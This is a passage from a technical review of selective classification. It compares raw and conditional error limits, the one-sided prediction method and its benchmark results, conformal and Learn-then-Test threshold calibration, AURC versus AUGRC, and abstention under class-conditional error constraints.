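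Dropping the requirement that the regions be disjoint can only increase the maximum, so with the best split, the sizes of the regions add up to at least the best coverage that disjoint regions could reach. Trimming removes at most the overlap, so the final coverage is within 2ε of the best.

Counting slightly differently halves the bound on this loss. An input that lies in m regions is a mistake for at least m − 1 of them, and trimming removes it from exactly m − 1. The coverage lost in trimming is therefore at most the sum of the one-sided errors, which is at most ε. Gangrade and colleagues give this smaller figure in their introduction, but their formal statement has 2ε because the sum in the proof counts twice any input that lies in two regions.

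Either version is useful mainly at small targets. With ε = 0.5%, the method loses at most one percentage point of coverage, but with ε = 10% it could lose 20. The guarantee is also weak on very hard problems. If every input were a coin toss between two classes, the best coverage under a raw limit would be 2ε, so even a method that accepted no inputs would satisfy a guarantee of losing no more than 2ε. The guarantee is most useful when the target is small and many inputs are easy, as in the image collections on which Gangrade and colleagues tested the method.

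### Trimming and the two kinds of limit

Trimming the regions never violates a raw limit. Each trimmed region is part of the original one, so its one-sided error cannot increase, and the errors still add up to at most ε.

The same step can break a conditional limit. For example, a classifier sorts photographs of cats and dogs with a conditional error target of 10%. Its cat region holds 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show dogs, and its dog region holds 1,000, of which 100 show cats, so both regions meet the target. If the 100 dogs in the cat region also lie in the dog region, and the trimming rule assigns them to the cat region, the dog region loses 100 correctly labelled photographs. It keeps 900, with the same 100 mistakes, so its conditional error rises to 11.1%. The classifier as a whole then makes 200 mistakes on 1,900 accepted photographs, or 10.5%.

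Trimming can push conditional error above the target, but only slightly when the target is small. If the one-sided errors add up to at most a share α of the summed sizes of the regions, trimming removes at most that share as well, so conditional error after trimming is at most α / (1 − α). For a target of 1%, this is 1.01%. A designer who wants to keep conditional error within α could train for α / (1 + α) instead. Using raw error simplifies the argument, but one-sided prediction does not depend on it.

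### From regions to a trained network

Gangrade and colleagues find regions of images by training a single neural network with one softmax output for each class. Region k contains the images whose k-th output exceeds a cut-off.

Gradient methods cannot optimise a count of accepted inputs, because the count jumps as inputs cross the cut-off, so Gangrade and colleagues replace it with smooth losses. For each class k, training raises the k-th output, f_k, on examples of that class by lowering the average of −log f_k(x) over them. A constraint limits the average of −log(1 − f_k(x)) over the examples of all other classes, which grows if f_k is also high on those examples. An earlier version took the first average over all examples, but it was unstable because f_k should be close to zero on examples of other classes, and the logarithm changes very steeply near zero. Averaging over class k alone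 amounts to maximising correct labels instead of all labels. The two differ by no more than the permitted error, so the theoretical loss of coverage rises from 2ε to 3ε.

Each of the K classes has its own constraint with its own limit, so the number of runs needed to try every combination of limits grows exponentially with K. Gangrade and colleagues therefore use a single parameter μ, which sets the penalty on the sum of the limits. Training then sets the individual limits and the weight of each constraint along with the network. The resulting loss resembles a common one that trains a network to tell each class from all the others, except that the class weights adjust during training.

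The network starts from one already trained for ordinary classification. Training updates the last layer in every pass through the data but the layers below it only in every twentieth pass, which preserves most of what the network has already learned about images. Gangrade and colleagues train with 30 values of μ and try 100 cut-offs for each, then measure coverage and raw error on held-out validation images. Of the 3,000 combinations, they keep those with validation error at or below ε and select the one with the highest coverage. Meeting the target on validation images does not guarantee meeting it on new ones, and some test errors were slightly above the target.

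If an input lies in two regions, the system chooses the class with the higher output. It therefore labels an input exactly when its largest softmax output reaches the cut-off. The simplest existing method applies the same rule to an ordinary network, so any improvement over it has to come from how the network was trained and chosen. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the same μ was best for all 20 targets that Gangrade and colleagues tried, from 0.5% to 10%, so they could use one network for every target and change only the cut-off. They had not expected this and took it as a hint that the training could be improved.

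The theoretical guarantee applies to the best possible regions, and it does not ensure that gradient training finds them. In the trained networks, the measured overlap between regions was at most 0.09% with a raw target of 2%, against a theoretical limit of 4%, and it was 0.00% with a target of 0.5%. Gangrade and colleagues attribute the small overlap mainly to the softmax. Its outputs add up to 1, so two of them can exceed the cut-off only if the cut-off is below one half.

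### Results at low error targets

The experiments, published in 2021, used three image collections: CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers), and Cats & Dogs. All methods used ResNet-32, a small standard network for images. The ordinary network, when it had to label every image, got 9.58% of test images wrong on CIFAR-10, 3.86% on SVHN and 5.72% on Cats & Dogs. The targets of 2%, 1% and 0.5% were well below these error rates.

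Gangrade and colleagues compared one-sided prediction with three methods. Softmax thresholding is the simple rule just described. SelectiveNet adds a network output that learns whether to accept the input. Deep Gamblers treats abstention as one more class and adjusts the training loss so that abstaining earns a partial reward. The table gives each method's coverage. The last columns give the raw error of one-sided prediction and the conditional error that it implies.

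| Data set | Raw target | One-sided prediction | Softmax threshold | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Raw error, one-sided | Conditional error, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 80.6% | 75.1% | 73.0% | 74.2% | 1.91% | 2.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 74.0% | 67.2% | 64.5% | 66.4% | 1.02% | 1.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 64.1% | 59.3% | 57.6% | 57.8% | 0.51% | 0.80% |
| SVHN | 2% | 95.8% | 95.7% | 93.5% | 94.8% | 1.99% | 2.08% |
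| SVHN | 1% | 90.1% | 88.4% | 86.5% | 89.5% | 1.03% | 1.14% |
| SVHN | 0.5% | 82.4% | 77.3% | 79.2% | 81.6% | 0.51% | 0.62% |
| Cats & Dogs | 2% | 90.5% | 88.2% | 84.3% | 87.4% | 1.98% | 2.19% |
| Cats & Dogs | 1% | 85.4% | 80.2% | 78.0% | 81.7% | 0.98% | 1.15% |
| Cats & Dogs | 0.5% | 78.7% | 73.2% | 70.5% | 74.5% | 0.49% | 0.62% |

One-sided prediction had the highest coverage in every row. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 at the strictest target, it labelled about 6,410 and got 51 wrong, while softmax thresholding labelled 5,930 and got 53 wrong. At that target, its coverage was 4.8 percentage points above the next-best method's on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on Cats & Dogs, but only 0.8 on SVHN, where Gangrade and colleagues suspect that all the methods are close to the highest coverage possible. They also report that it had lower error than the other three methods when coverage was fixed at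 90% and 95%.

The results also show that avoiding each mistake takes more rejections as the error target gets smaller. On CIFAR-10, lowering the target from 2% to 1% meant rejecting 660 more images to avoid 89 mistakes, or about seven rejections per mistake. Lowering it from 1% to 0.5% meant rejecting another 990 images to avoid 51 mistakes, or about 19 per mistake.

The table of results has a single figure for each method and target, with no spread over repeated training runs, so a lead of less than a point may be due to chance. Gangrade and colleagues could also choose among networks trained with 30 values of μ for one-sided prediction, but could tune only the threshold for softmax thresholding. This difference may explain some of one-sided prediction's lead over softmax thresholding, but it cannot explain the lead over SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, for which they tried 40 settings each.

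### Reading these figures beside other papers

Most later papers report conditional error, so their tables can't be compared directly with this one. On CIFAR-10, one-sided prediction's raw error of 0.51% at 64.1% coverage is a conditional error of 0.80%, and it would have to reject more inputs to bring that down to 0.5%. It leads softmax thresholding on either measure, since that method had a conditional error of 0.89% at lower coverage. On SVHN, the comparison with Deep Gamblers is less clear, because Deep Gamblers had a conditional error of 0.60% at 81.6% coverage and one-sided prediction had 0.62% at 82.4%.

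The problem seems to have arisen in the most direct later comparison. In *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022) save copies of a network at many points during training and reject an input if the copies still disagree with the final label late in training. This works with any network whose intermediate versions were kept, and needs no special loss. On CIFAR-10 with a 0.5% target, they report 74.2% coverage against 64.1% for one-sided prediction. On SVHN the two methods were within two points of each other at every target, and on Cats & Dogs at 0.5% one-sided prediction had higher coverage, at 78.7% against 77.5%.

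Rabanser and colleagues define accuracy over accepted inputs only, so their own errors should be conditional. However, their figures for one-sided prediction and the three older methods exactly match those of Gangrade and colleagues, which are raw errors by definition. If the table mixes the two kinds of error, it understates the newer method's performance. Its 0.49% on CIFAR-10 would be a raw error of 0.36%, at ten points more coverage. On Cats & Dogs, its raw error would be 0.39%, against 0.49% for one-sided prediction. That difference could account for the one clear lead that the older method kept.

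The largest benchmark, *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024), covers 18 methods and 44 data sets but leaves out one-sided prediction. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues call it the only method they know of that explicitly addresses the error-constrained form, but note that its code has not been fully released. They also define that form with a limit on conditional error, which is not the limit that Gangrade and colleagues used.

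Their results do cover rival methods from the 2021 experiments. Softmax thresholding, alone or averaged over several networks, had the lowest average error on both two-class and many-class data, and Deep Gamblers was among the two worst methods on two-class data. Gangrade and colleagues had likewise found that SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers did not meaningfully improve on softmax thresholding. But many of the differences were not statistically significant, and at each coverage between 8 and 14 methods were in the top group.

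Pugnana and colleagues also ran 16 of the methods with a limit on conditional error. At their strictest target, a tenth of the error of always guessing the most common class, the highest average coverage was 56%. It came from a version of softmax thresholding that sets the threshold by cross-validation, so no data have to be held back from training. They did not rerun one-sided prediction, and apparently neither did Rabanser and colleagues, so it is unclear whether it would have done better.

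## Which error rate is easier to guarantee from a sample?

Gangrade and colleagues chose thresholds that met the target on validation images, but some of the test errors were slightly above it. A designer who needs a guarantee has to choose the threshold more carefully. The guarantees below apply to a fixed network and confidence score, with the rejection threshold chosen using a calibration set of n held-out labelled examples. They assume that these examples and the future inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. The limit on error holds even if the model or its confidence score is poor, but a poor score reduces coverage.

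### Raw error: count the mistakes and add one

On the calibration set, raw error is the number of accepted mistakes divided by n. Loosening the threshold never removes an accepted mistake, and n is fixed, so the measured raw error can only rise or stay the same.

Conformal risk control is a method of choosing a threshold for errors that behave like this. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives the rule for any loss between 0 and 1 that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. For raw error, the designer chooses the loosest threshold with

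(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

The added 1 allows for a possible mistake on the next input. With n = 5,000 and ε = 0.5%, the number of accepted errors plus one can be at most 25.005, so the rule permits 24 errors. Simply taking 0.5% of 5,000 would permit 25.

The proof is short if no two examples share a score. The rule sets the threshold just above the score of the 25th most confident mistake in the calibration set. Adding the next input to the calibration set gives a pool of 5,001 examples. The classifier accepts and mislabels this input only if it ranks among the 25 most confident mistakes in the pool. The new input is equally likely to be any of the 5,001, so the probability is at most 25/5,001, or 0.4999%.

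This guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. A clinic uses one threshold from one calibration set, and the true raw error at that threshold may be above or below the target. If the classifier makes many mistakes at full coverage, the binomial distribution gives the spread of the true raw error across calibration sets. About 47% of calibration sets of 5,000 would give a true raw error above 0.5%, and about 5% would give one above 0.67%.

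To get a guarantee about the threshold it actually uses, the clinic can permit 16 mistakes instead of 24. The true raw error then exceeds 0.5% for fewer than 5% of calibration sets. One binomial calculation, made at the threshold where the true raw error is exactly 0.5%, covers every threshold. The clinic exceeds that rate only if it picks a looser threshold, and a looser threshold can show 16 mistakes or fewer only if the one at exactly 0.5% does too. The clinic can therefore search all the thresholds without lowering the limit further.

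### Conformal prediction and the empty set

A conformal predictor gives each input a set of labels, and a calibration step makes these sets large enough to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, again on average over calibration sets. The clinic can turn such a predictor into a selective classifier by acting only on sets with exactly one label. A scan with the set {benign} gets that label, and a scan with the set {benign, malignant} goes to the specialist. An automatic label is wrong only when the set misses the true label, so raw error is at most ε. The guarantee for conditional error is weaker, at most ε/c, because all the misses may fall on single-label sets.

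With more than two classes, this limit is usually loose. A set with several labels can also miss the true one, and that miss counts toward ε even though a person handles the input. Suppose a digit reader has ε = 1% and such misses occur on 0.4% of all inputs. Raw error is then at most 0.6%, and a designer who applied the counting rule directly could have used the other 0.4% to accept more inputs. With two classes and no empty sets, only single-label sets can miss, so the miss rate equals raw error.

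The argument fails if the designer represents abstention as an empty set. An empty set never contains the true label, so every rejection counts as a miss, and the miss rate becomes (1 − c) + raw error. For the clinic's original classifier, which accepts 20% of scans, the miss rate is 80% + 1% = 81%. To bring it down to 1%, the classifier would have to label 99% of all scans correctly, and abstaining cannot help it do that.

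Abstention should instead correspond to the set of all labels, which always contains the correct label, so the miss rate exactly equals raw error. Gangrade and colleagues use this correspondence to translate between their regions and an older approach based on confidence sets, which gives each class a set of inputs that might belong to it. Together, the sets cover every possible input, and the system rejects inputs that lie in more than one. To convert a selective classifier into this form, they add all the rejected inputs to every class's set, so a rejected input keeps every label.

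*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) does represent abstention as an empty set. It avoids the problem by measuring error only over inputs with non-empty sets. This is conditional error, which needs a different kind of guarantee.

### Conditional error can rise and fall

The denominator of conditional error is the number of accepted examples, which changes with the threshold and the calibration set. Suppose the target is 1%, the most confident example is wrong and the next 99 are right. Measured conditional error is 100% with one example accepted, 2% with 50 and 1% with 100, so the classifier misses its target until it has accepted 100 examples. If the 101st is also wrong, the rate jumps to 1.98% and returns to 1% at 200 examples at the earliest. As the threshold is lowered, the classifier can therefore meet the target, miss it and meet it again.

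The rearranged limit behind the best rule for conditional error, E[(r − α) g] ≤ 0, removes the ratio. The designer does not know r(x), but can put each example's outcome in its place:

E[(error − α) × accepted] ≤ 0,

where *error* is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and *accepted* is 1 or 0 in the same way. An accepted correct label adds −α to this average and an accepted mistake adds 1 − α, so with α = 1%, 99 correct labels pay for one mistake.

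The linear form is easier to average, but it can still rise and fall as the threshold loosens, so the usual proof of conformal risk control doesn't apply. That proof compares the chosen threshold with the one the designer would have chosen if the next input had also been in the calibration set. The chosen threshold is at least as strict, and for raw error a stricter threshold never increases the next input's loss. In the linear form, a stricter threshold can increase the loss, because rejecting an input that would have been labeled correctly changes its contribution from −α to 0.

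### A threshold that passes on the sample

It is tempting to apply the linear form in the same way as the raw rule, by choosing the loosest threshold with

accepted errors + 1 ≤ α × accepted examples.

Linear Expectation Constraints, a method published earlier in 2026, uses this rule. Its inventors claimed that it keeps conditional error within α on average over calibration sets. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier paper, gives an exact counterexample. In it, the target is α = 20%, and the classifier's labels, right or wrong, fall into four bands of confidence.

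| Band, most confident first | Labels | Conditional error after accepting this band |
|---|---|---|
| First 10% of inputs | all right | 0% |
| Next 10% | all wrong | 50% |
| Next 40% | all right | 16.7% |
| Last 40% | all wrong | 50% |

The true conditional error meets the target up to a coverage of 12.5%, and again between 50% and 62.5%. The designer has 25 calibration examples. In a sample with the expected proportions, the first three bands hold 15 examples, of which 2.5 are mistakes. The rule does not accept these bands because 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 exceeds 0.2 × 15 = 3. It tends to accept when the sample contains fewer mistakes than expected, which makes the classifier look safer than it is.

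Wang and colleagues added up the results over all 3,276 ways in which 25 examples can fall into four bands. The rule rejects everything in 54% of samples. Overall, it accepts 26.0% of inputs, and its error among accepted inputs is 20.8%, above the target.

The counterexample disproves the general guarantee, although the excess is small, the sample is tiny and the distribution is artificial. The same rule also exceeded its target on real data. Wang and colleagues tested it on three sets of questions with four language models and five targets, averaging over 100 random splits of each set. The measured conditional error was above the target in 21 of the 60 combinations, but clearly above it in only four. The largest relative excess was on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where one model had an error of 7.3% against a target of 5%, at a coverage of 2.6%.

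Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, apply conformal risk control to losses that may rise and fall across a list of m candidate settings. They prove that, with n examples, the average loss exceeds the target by at most an amount of order √(log m / n), and that for some distributions the excess is that large. With 100 settings and 5,000 examples, their bound on the excess is 2.5 percentage points, which is modest relative to a target of 20% but five times a target of 0.5%.

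For conditional error, the excess also has to be divided by coverage. If the average in the linear form is at most β instead of 0, then

conditional error ≤ α + β/c,

because the average in the linear form equals c × (conditional error − α). A slack of 0.001 adds half a percentage point to conditional error at 20% coverage and five points at 2%. A raw error guarantee with the same slack would be off by only 0.1 points at any coverage.

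The designer also can't always cancel the slack by lowering the target. Aldirawi and colleagues lower it by the size of their bound, but the guarantee then needs a fallback setting whose true average loss is already below the lowered target. For raw error, rejecting everything meets this requirement. In the linear form, it gives a loss of exactly 0, which leaves no margin below the limit, so the designer has to find a threshold that accepts some inputs and is known to be better than the target.

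### Testing each threshold

If the designer fixes a threshold before looking at the calibration data, the random denominator is no longer a difficulty. Among the examples that the threshold accepts, the number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution whose rate is the true conditional error. Learn then Test uses this fact in three steps:

1. List m thresholds without using the calibration set.
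2. For each one, compute the probability of seeing so few mistakes among the accepted examples if the true conditional error were exactly α.
3. Keep the thresholds for which this probability is at most δ/m, where δ is the tolerated chance of failure, and use the loosest of them.

Dividing δ by m, the Bonferroni correction, ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold on the final list has a true conditional error of at most α. The designer can then pick any of them, even using the same data to choose. This guarantee applies to the threshold in use, so it is stronger than one that holds only on average over calibration sets. Geifman and El-Yaniv had already given high-probability guarantees of this kind in 2017, including the one for ImageNet at 2% error.

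The correction makes each test noticeably stricter. With 1,000 accepted examples, a conditional target of 2.5% and δ = 5%, a single test permits 16 mistakes, while with 20 thresholds on the list, each test permits 11.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the correction. The designer fixes the order of the tests in advance, runs each one at the full δ and stops at the first failure. This suits raw error, where the natural order runs from strict to loose. For conditional error, the strictest thresholds accept so few examples that they may fail for lack of evidence, in which case the search ends before it reaches the useful ones. In their ImageNet experiment, they leave out every threshold that accepts fewer than 25 examples. They also offer a version that starts from several points and divides δ among them.

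### Measuring how much one example matters

Angelopoulos (2026) keeps the weaker, average guarantee and looks for a smaller correction. The idea is that a threshold chosen from n examples is nearly as safe as one chosen from n + 1 if a single example hardly affects the choice. Rank the calibration examples by confidence, and let K be the largest number of places the threshold moves when one example is removed. The slack in the linear form is then at most

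β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1).

With α = 10% and n = 1,000, each place adds about 0.0018. K is at most the number of ranks at which the running error rate is in a thin band just above the target. If the score ranks inputs well, the error rate crosses that band quickly and K is small. If the error rate stays near the target over many ranks, one example can move the threshold a long way.

Because E[K] isn't known in advance, Angelopoulos estimates the slack by resampling the calibration set, then lowers the error target by that amount. On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a required accuracy of 90%, the estimate was 0.006. Accuracy was just below 90% without the correction and slightly above it with the correction, while Learn then Test was much more cautious. The resampled estimate has no proven guarantee, and Angelopoulos leaves finding one to future work.

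Angelopoulos and Wang and colleagues also differ on how to convert the slack β into a bound on error among accepted inputs. Angelopoulos's formal result subtracts β from the accuracy of accepted labels without dividing by the coverage c. Wang and colleagues point out that a bound on the average loss alone gives only β/c, so it does not establish the stronger statement. If β is 0.006, dividing by coverage would give a slack in conditional error of one percentage point at 60% coverage and six at 10%.

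### Searching outwards from a safe threshold

Wang and colleagues remove all the slack by starting from a threshold that is safer than necessary, called an anchor. Its margin is coverage × (α − conditional error), the amount by which the linear form is below zero. The designer first uses a separate labelled set to find an anchor and prove a lower bound on its margin. The designer then checks the anchor and the next h examples in the calibration set, in order of confidence, and picks the loosest threshold that passes.

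The margin determines how large h may be. A new input falls within the h places beyond the anchor with probability at most h/(n + 1). In the worst case all such inputs are mistakes, and each costs 1 − α. The search is safe as long as the anchor's margin covers this cost, so, apart from a small allowance for samples on which the anchor itself fails,

(1 − α) × h ≤ (n + 1) × margin.

In one run on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, a target of 20%, a proven margin of 0.0806 and 2,738 calibration questions permitted h = 275. Over 100 runs with the same model, the anchor alone answered 67.3% of the questions, and the search raised this to 77.5%. Conditional error rose from 5.4% to 7.8%, still far below the target.

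The guarantee is that, with probability at least 95% over the data used to select and certify the anchor, conditional error averaged over calibration sets is at most α. Learn then Test gives a stronger guarantee because it applies to the particular threshold in use. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods in all 60 combinations, and Learn then Test had higher coverage (it answered more questions) in 51, the same coverage in three and lower coverage in six. The table gives coverage followed by conditional error for one model, Qwen2.5-32B. The last two methods used the same number of labels.

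| Questions | Target α | Loosest passing threshold, no guarantee | Anchored search | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 100.0%, 16.0% | 77.5%, 7.8% | 99.9%, 16.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5% | 65.8%, 5.0% | 40.2%, 1.6% | 58.6%, 3.6% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | 63.8%, 20.2% | 39.0%, 10.4% | 57.7%, 16.9% |
| TriviaQA | 5% | 8.4%, 6.3% | 0% | 0% |

Much of the gap comes from the choice of anchor. The main experiments used the anchor with the largest margin, which often accepts far fewer questions than it could. When Wang and colleagues used the loosest certified anchor instead, coverage on CommonsenseQA at the 20% target rose from 77.5% to almost 100%. Nearly all of the result then came from the certification step, which is itself a high-probability test of a list of thresholds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments show no practical advantage over Learn then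 Test. Their method's main contribution is to show what the linear rule lacked.

### A certificate that can come back empty

A limit on conditional error does not control how many inputs the classifier accepts. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, therefore also certify a minimum coverage. Their procedure checks each setting on a list drawn up in advance. It computes the sample average of the linear form, adds a safety margin and requires the total to be at most zero. It also requires a lower confidence limit for coverage to reach the minimum. Among the settings that pass both checks, it chooses the one with the best guaranteed value to the user, including a penalty for each abstention. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen setting meets both the error limit and the coverage minimum. If no setting passes, the procedure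 returns "infeasible".

Yu and Liu's safety margin depends on how much the linear form varies in the sample. At low coverage, most examples contribute exactly zero, so the variation is small. A cruder margin uses only the largest and smallest possible values, so it doesn't shrink when the variation does. After division by coverage c, the cruder margin grows as 1/c as coverage falls, while the main term of Yu and Liu's margin grows as 1/√c. At 1% coverage, these factors are 100 and 10. The improvement holds only under certain conditions, and a simpler bound did better on one image-segmentation data set with highly variable losses.

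The certificate requires independent examples from a single source, a bounded loss, and separate data for building and certifying the model. The calibration set must also grow as the minimum coverage shrinks. With 35 settings, δ = 5% and a minimum coverage of 1%, it must contain about 32,000 labelled examples.

Yu and Liu ran 16 configurations on synthetic data, 30 times each, and the result was often "infeasible". Four configurations with 25,000 examples produced a certificate every time, four with 5,000 examples did so in seven or eight of the 30 runs, and the other eight never did. None of the 150 certified settings exceeded its limits on held-out data. A safe setting may exist even when the result is infeasible, because the sample may be too small to prove that the setting is safe.

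### How much of the advantage is real

Raw error is easier to guarantee partly because the guarantee is weaker. At a known coverage c, a raw limit of ε is equivalent to a conditional limit of ε/c, and proving either takes about the same evidence. Suppose a threshold chosen in advance accepts a fifth of all inputs, and 1,000 of the 5,000 calibration examples. At 95% confidence, the test allows up to 16 mistakes among the accepted examples for either a raw limit of 0.5% or a conditional limit of 2.5%.

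The raw test's main advantage appears when the designer has to search for the threshold. It still permits 16 mistakes at the loosest threshold the search can find, because measured raw error never falls as the threshold loosens. The conditional test permits 11 if the designer corrects for 20 candidate thresholds. The raw test also doesn't need a list of candidates, a safe anchor or a minimum number of accepted examples.

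A designer who cares about conditional error can still use this advantage, because measuring coverage takes no labels. Suppose the clinic wants a conditional error of at most 2.5% and expects to accept at least 20% of scans. It sets ε = 0.5%, finds the loosest threshold with 16 mistakes or fewer among its 5,000 labelled scans, and measures coverage at that threshold on a large unlabelled archive. If coverage is 20% or more, the conditional limit holds with 95% confidence. If coverage is 30%, conditional error is at most 1.7%, and the clinic has rejected more scans than it needed to. If coverage is only 10%, the same raw guarantee allows conditional error of up to 5%, so the clinic must try again with a smaller ε and divide its 5% chance of failure among the attempts.

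## When does a low overall error mislead?

A limit of ε on overall error applies to the average over all inputs. The permitted mistakes may all fall in a set that makes up a share p of the inputs, so the error rate within that set can be as high as ε/p. If p is no larger than ε, the classifier can label every input in the set wrongly and still meet the limit. The set could be the accepted inputs, in which case p is the coverage, or the patients with a rare disease.

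If a classifier accepts only 1% of inputs, a 1% limit on overall error allows every automatic label to be wrong. A doctor who has to act on one of these labels therefore needs the error rate among accepted inputs.

### Withholding answers at random

Rejecting inputs at random lowers the overall error but not the error among accepted inputs, so a designer can meet a target for overall error without knowing which labels are wrong.

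Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, argue that common tests of language models that abstain can mislead. They compare a model that answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly, with one that answers 80%, 90% of them correctly. The first model's overall error is 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but it answers only 4.95% of all questions correctly, against 72%. Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing what to withhold, since the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

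Zhang and colleagues therefore compare methods at the same coverage. If abstaining leaves the answers themselves unchanged, then

conditional error = (e₀ − (1 − c) × w) / c,

where e₀ is the error at full coverage and w is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. Random withholding makes w equal to e₀, and the formula then gives e₀ at every coverage. Conditional error falls only if w is above e₀.

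They used this formula, with an extra term for changes in the answers, to examine TruthRL, which trains a language model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Averaged over three models and three sets of questions, 84.3% of the questions that the trained models declined were ones the original models had got wrong. When the original models instead abstained using a threshold on a good confidence score, at the same coverage, the figure was 84.6%. TruthRL still had the lower conditional error, but only because its models had learned to answer more questions correctly.

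### Comparing systems at every threshold

Random withholding distorts a comparison only if the systems answer different shares of the inputs. Traub and colleagues remove this difference by measuring every system at every coverage from 0 to 1. They keep conditional error for a system that runs at one fixed threshold, but to compare methods before anyone has chosen a threshold, they average raw error:

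AUGRC = ∫₀¹ (raw error at coverage c) dc.

The letters stand for "area under the generalized risk coverage curve". The older and more common score, AURC, averages conditional error instead:

AURC = ∫₀¹ (conditional error at coverage c) dc.

In the uniform example, where P(Y=1|x) = x, the AUGRC is 8.3% for the best rule and 12.5% for random rejection. Rejecting inputs at random doesn't improve the score because AUGRC averages over the same range of coverage for every system.

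The two scores weight individual mistakes very differently. Suppose a mistake has a higher confidence score than a share u of all inputs. The system then accepts it at every coverage from 1 − u to 1. AUGRC counts it equally at each of these levels, so its weight is u. AURC divides by coverage, so the weight becomes

∫ dc/c from 1 − u to 1 = −ln(1 − u).

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and shows that AURC is an error rate weighted by these weights. A mistake of median confidence has a weight of 0.50 in AUGRC and 0.69 in AURC. For a mistake with higher confidence than 99.9% of inputs, the weights are 0.999 and 6.9. The AURC weight has no upper limit, so a few very confident mistakes can outweigh many ordinary ones.

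Two hypothetical systems are each tested on 100 inputs. System A makes one mistake, on its most confident input. System B makes seven, all close to the middle of its ranking. AURC is 5.2% for A and 4.8% for B, so B scores better despite making seven times as many mistakes. AUGRC is 1% for A and 3.5% for B. A user who wants only the most confident 40% of labels would also prefer B, because it makes no mistakes there, but A is safer at most higher coverages.

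AUGRC also separates neatly into accuracy and ranking. Let s be the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Then

AUGRC = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × (1 − s) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²,

where accuracy means accuracy at full coverage. Raising either accuracy or s while the other stays the same always lowers AUGRC.

AURC can be worse for the better of two confidence scores. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that a confidence score from Deep Gamblers came with higher accuracy and a better ranking than a rival score, but the rival had the better AURC. The Deep Gamblers score had a higher AURC largely because of a few very confident mistakes. Four of the 446 mistakes produced the peaks in error among accepted inputs up to a coverage of about 27%. The photographs behind the most confident mistakes were highly ambiguous or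 mislabelled, so AURC may partly measure errors in the test data.

In Traub and colleagues' benchmark, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed which confidence scores took the top three places on five of the six data sets. They repeated the ranking on 500 resamples of each test set and found it stable under either measure, so chance in the test data is an unlikely explanation. The benchmark can't show which measure is right. The case for AUGRC rests on the weights it uses, and it is weaker for a designer who already knows that the system will run at low coverage. Traub and colleagues suggest averaging only over the relevant range of coverage in such cases.

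### Rare classes

Suppose a disease affects 0.1% of patients, or 10 out of 10,000. A classifier that labels everybody healthy misses every case, but its raw error is 0.1%, so it meets a raw error limit of 0.1%. Since its coverage is 100%, it is also an optimal solution to the error-constrained problem. Limiting conditional error instead doesn't help, because the two rates are equal at full coverage. Class-conditional error does reveal the failure, because it is 100% for sick patients.

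Now suppose that nine of the ten sick patients are among the 500 with the highest risk scores. The classifier can refer those 500 to a doctor and label the remaining 9,500 healthy. It misses one case, so the class-conditional error for sick patients drops to 10%, at 95% coverage.

The clinic could get the same protection from a raw limit of 0.01%, since 0.01% divided by 0.1% is 10%. But it would have to know how common the disease is, and the limit would also apply to false alarms, allowing only one mistake in total per 10,000 patients. Separate limits let the clinic be strict about missed cases and more lenient about false alarms.

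Lei proposed a method with such limits for two classes in 2014. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, work out how much data the problem requires. As in the approach based on confidence sets, each class has a region of inputs that might belong to it, C₀ or C₁, and the system abstains where the two overlap. The designer sets a limit for each class, a₀ and a₁, and wants to

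minimise P(X ∈ C₀ and X ∈ C₁), subject to P(X ∉ C₀ | Y = 0) ≤ a₀ and P(X ∉ C₁ | Y = 1) ≤ a₁.

A member of class 1 can receive a wrong label only if it lies outside C₁, so the limits control the class-conditional errors. The classifier can assign any input outside both regions to class 0 without breaking either limit.

Lei described the best possible regions and estimated them from class probabilities. Kalan and colleagues choose regions from a fixed family and measure its complexity by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the family can divide in every possible way. With n labelled examples, the abstention rate of the learned regions exceeds that of the best pair in the family by at most about √(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that no learner can improve on this rate for every distribution, so halving the unnecessary abstention takes about four times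 as many examples.

The learned regions may also exceed each class's limit by a small amount, which shrinks only as the number of examples from that class grows. Only ten of 10,000 patients have the disease, so this amount is roughly 30 times as large for sick patients as for healthy ones. This makes the limit for sick patients, which matters most, the hardest to enforce.

A learner that doesn't randomise needs slack, as a simple case shows. Suppose the family has only three regions. Two don't overlap and each miss exactly 5% of their own class, and the third contains every input. With both limits at 5%, the best solution never abstains. If the designer demands an error strictly below 5%, both classes have to use the third region, and the system abstains on every input. Kalan and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the designer knows the exact distribution. A learner that has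 only a sample can't distinguish an error of 5% from one of 5.01%, so without slack it may end up abstaining on every input.

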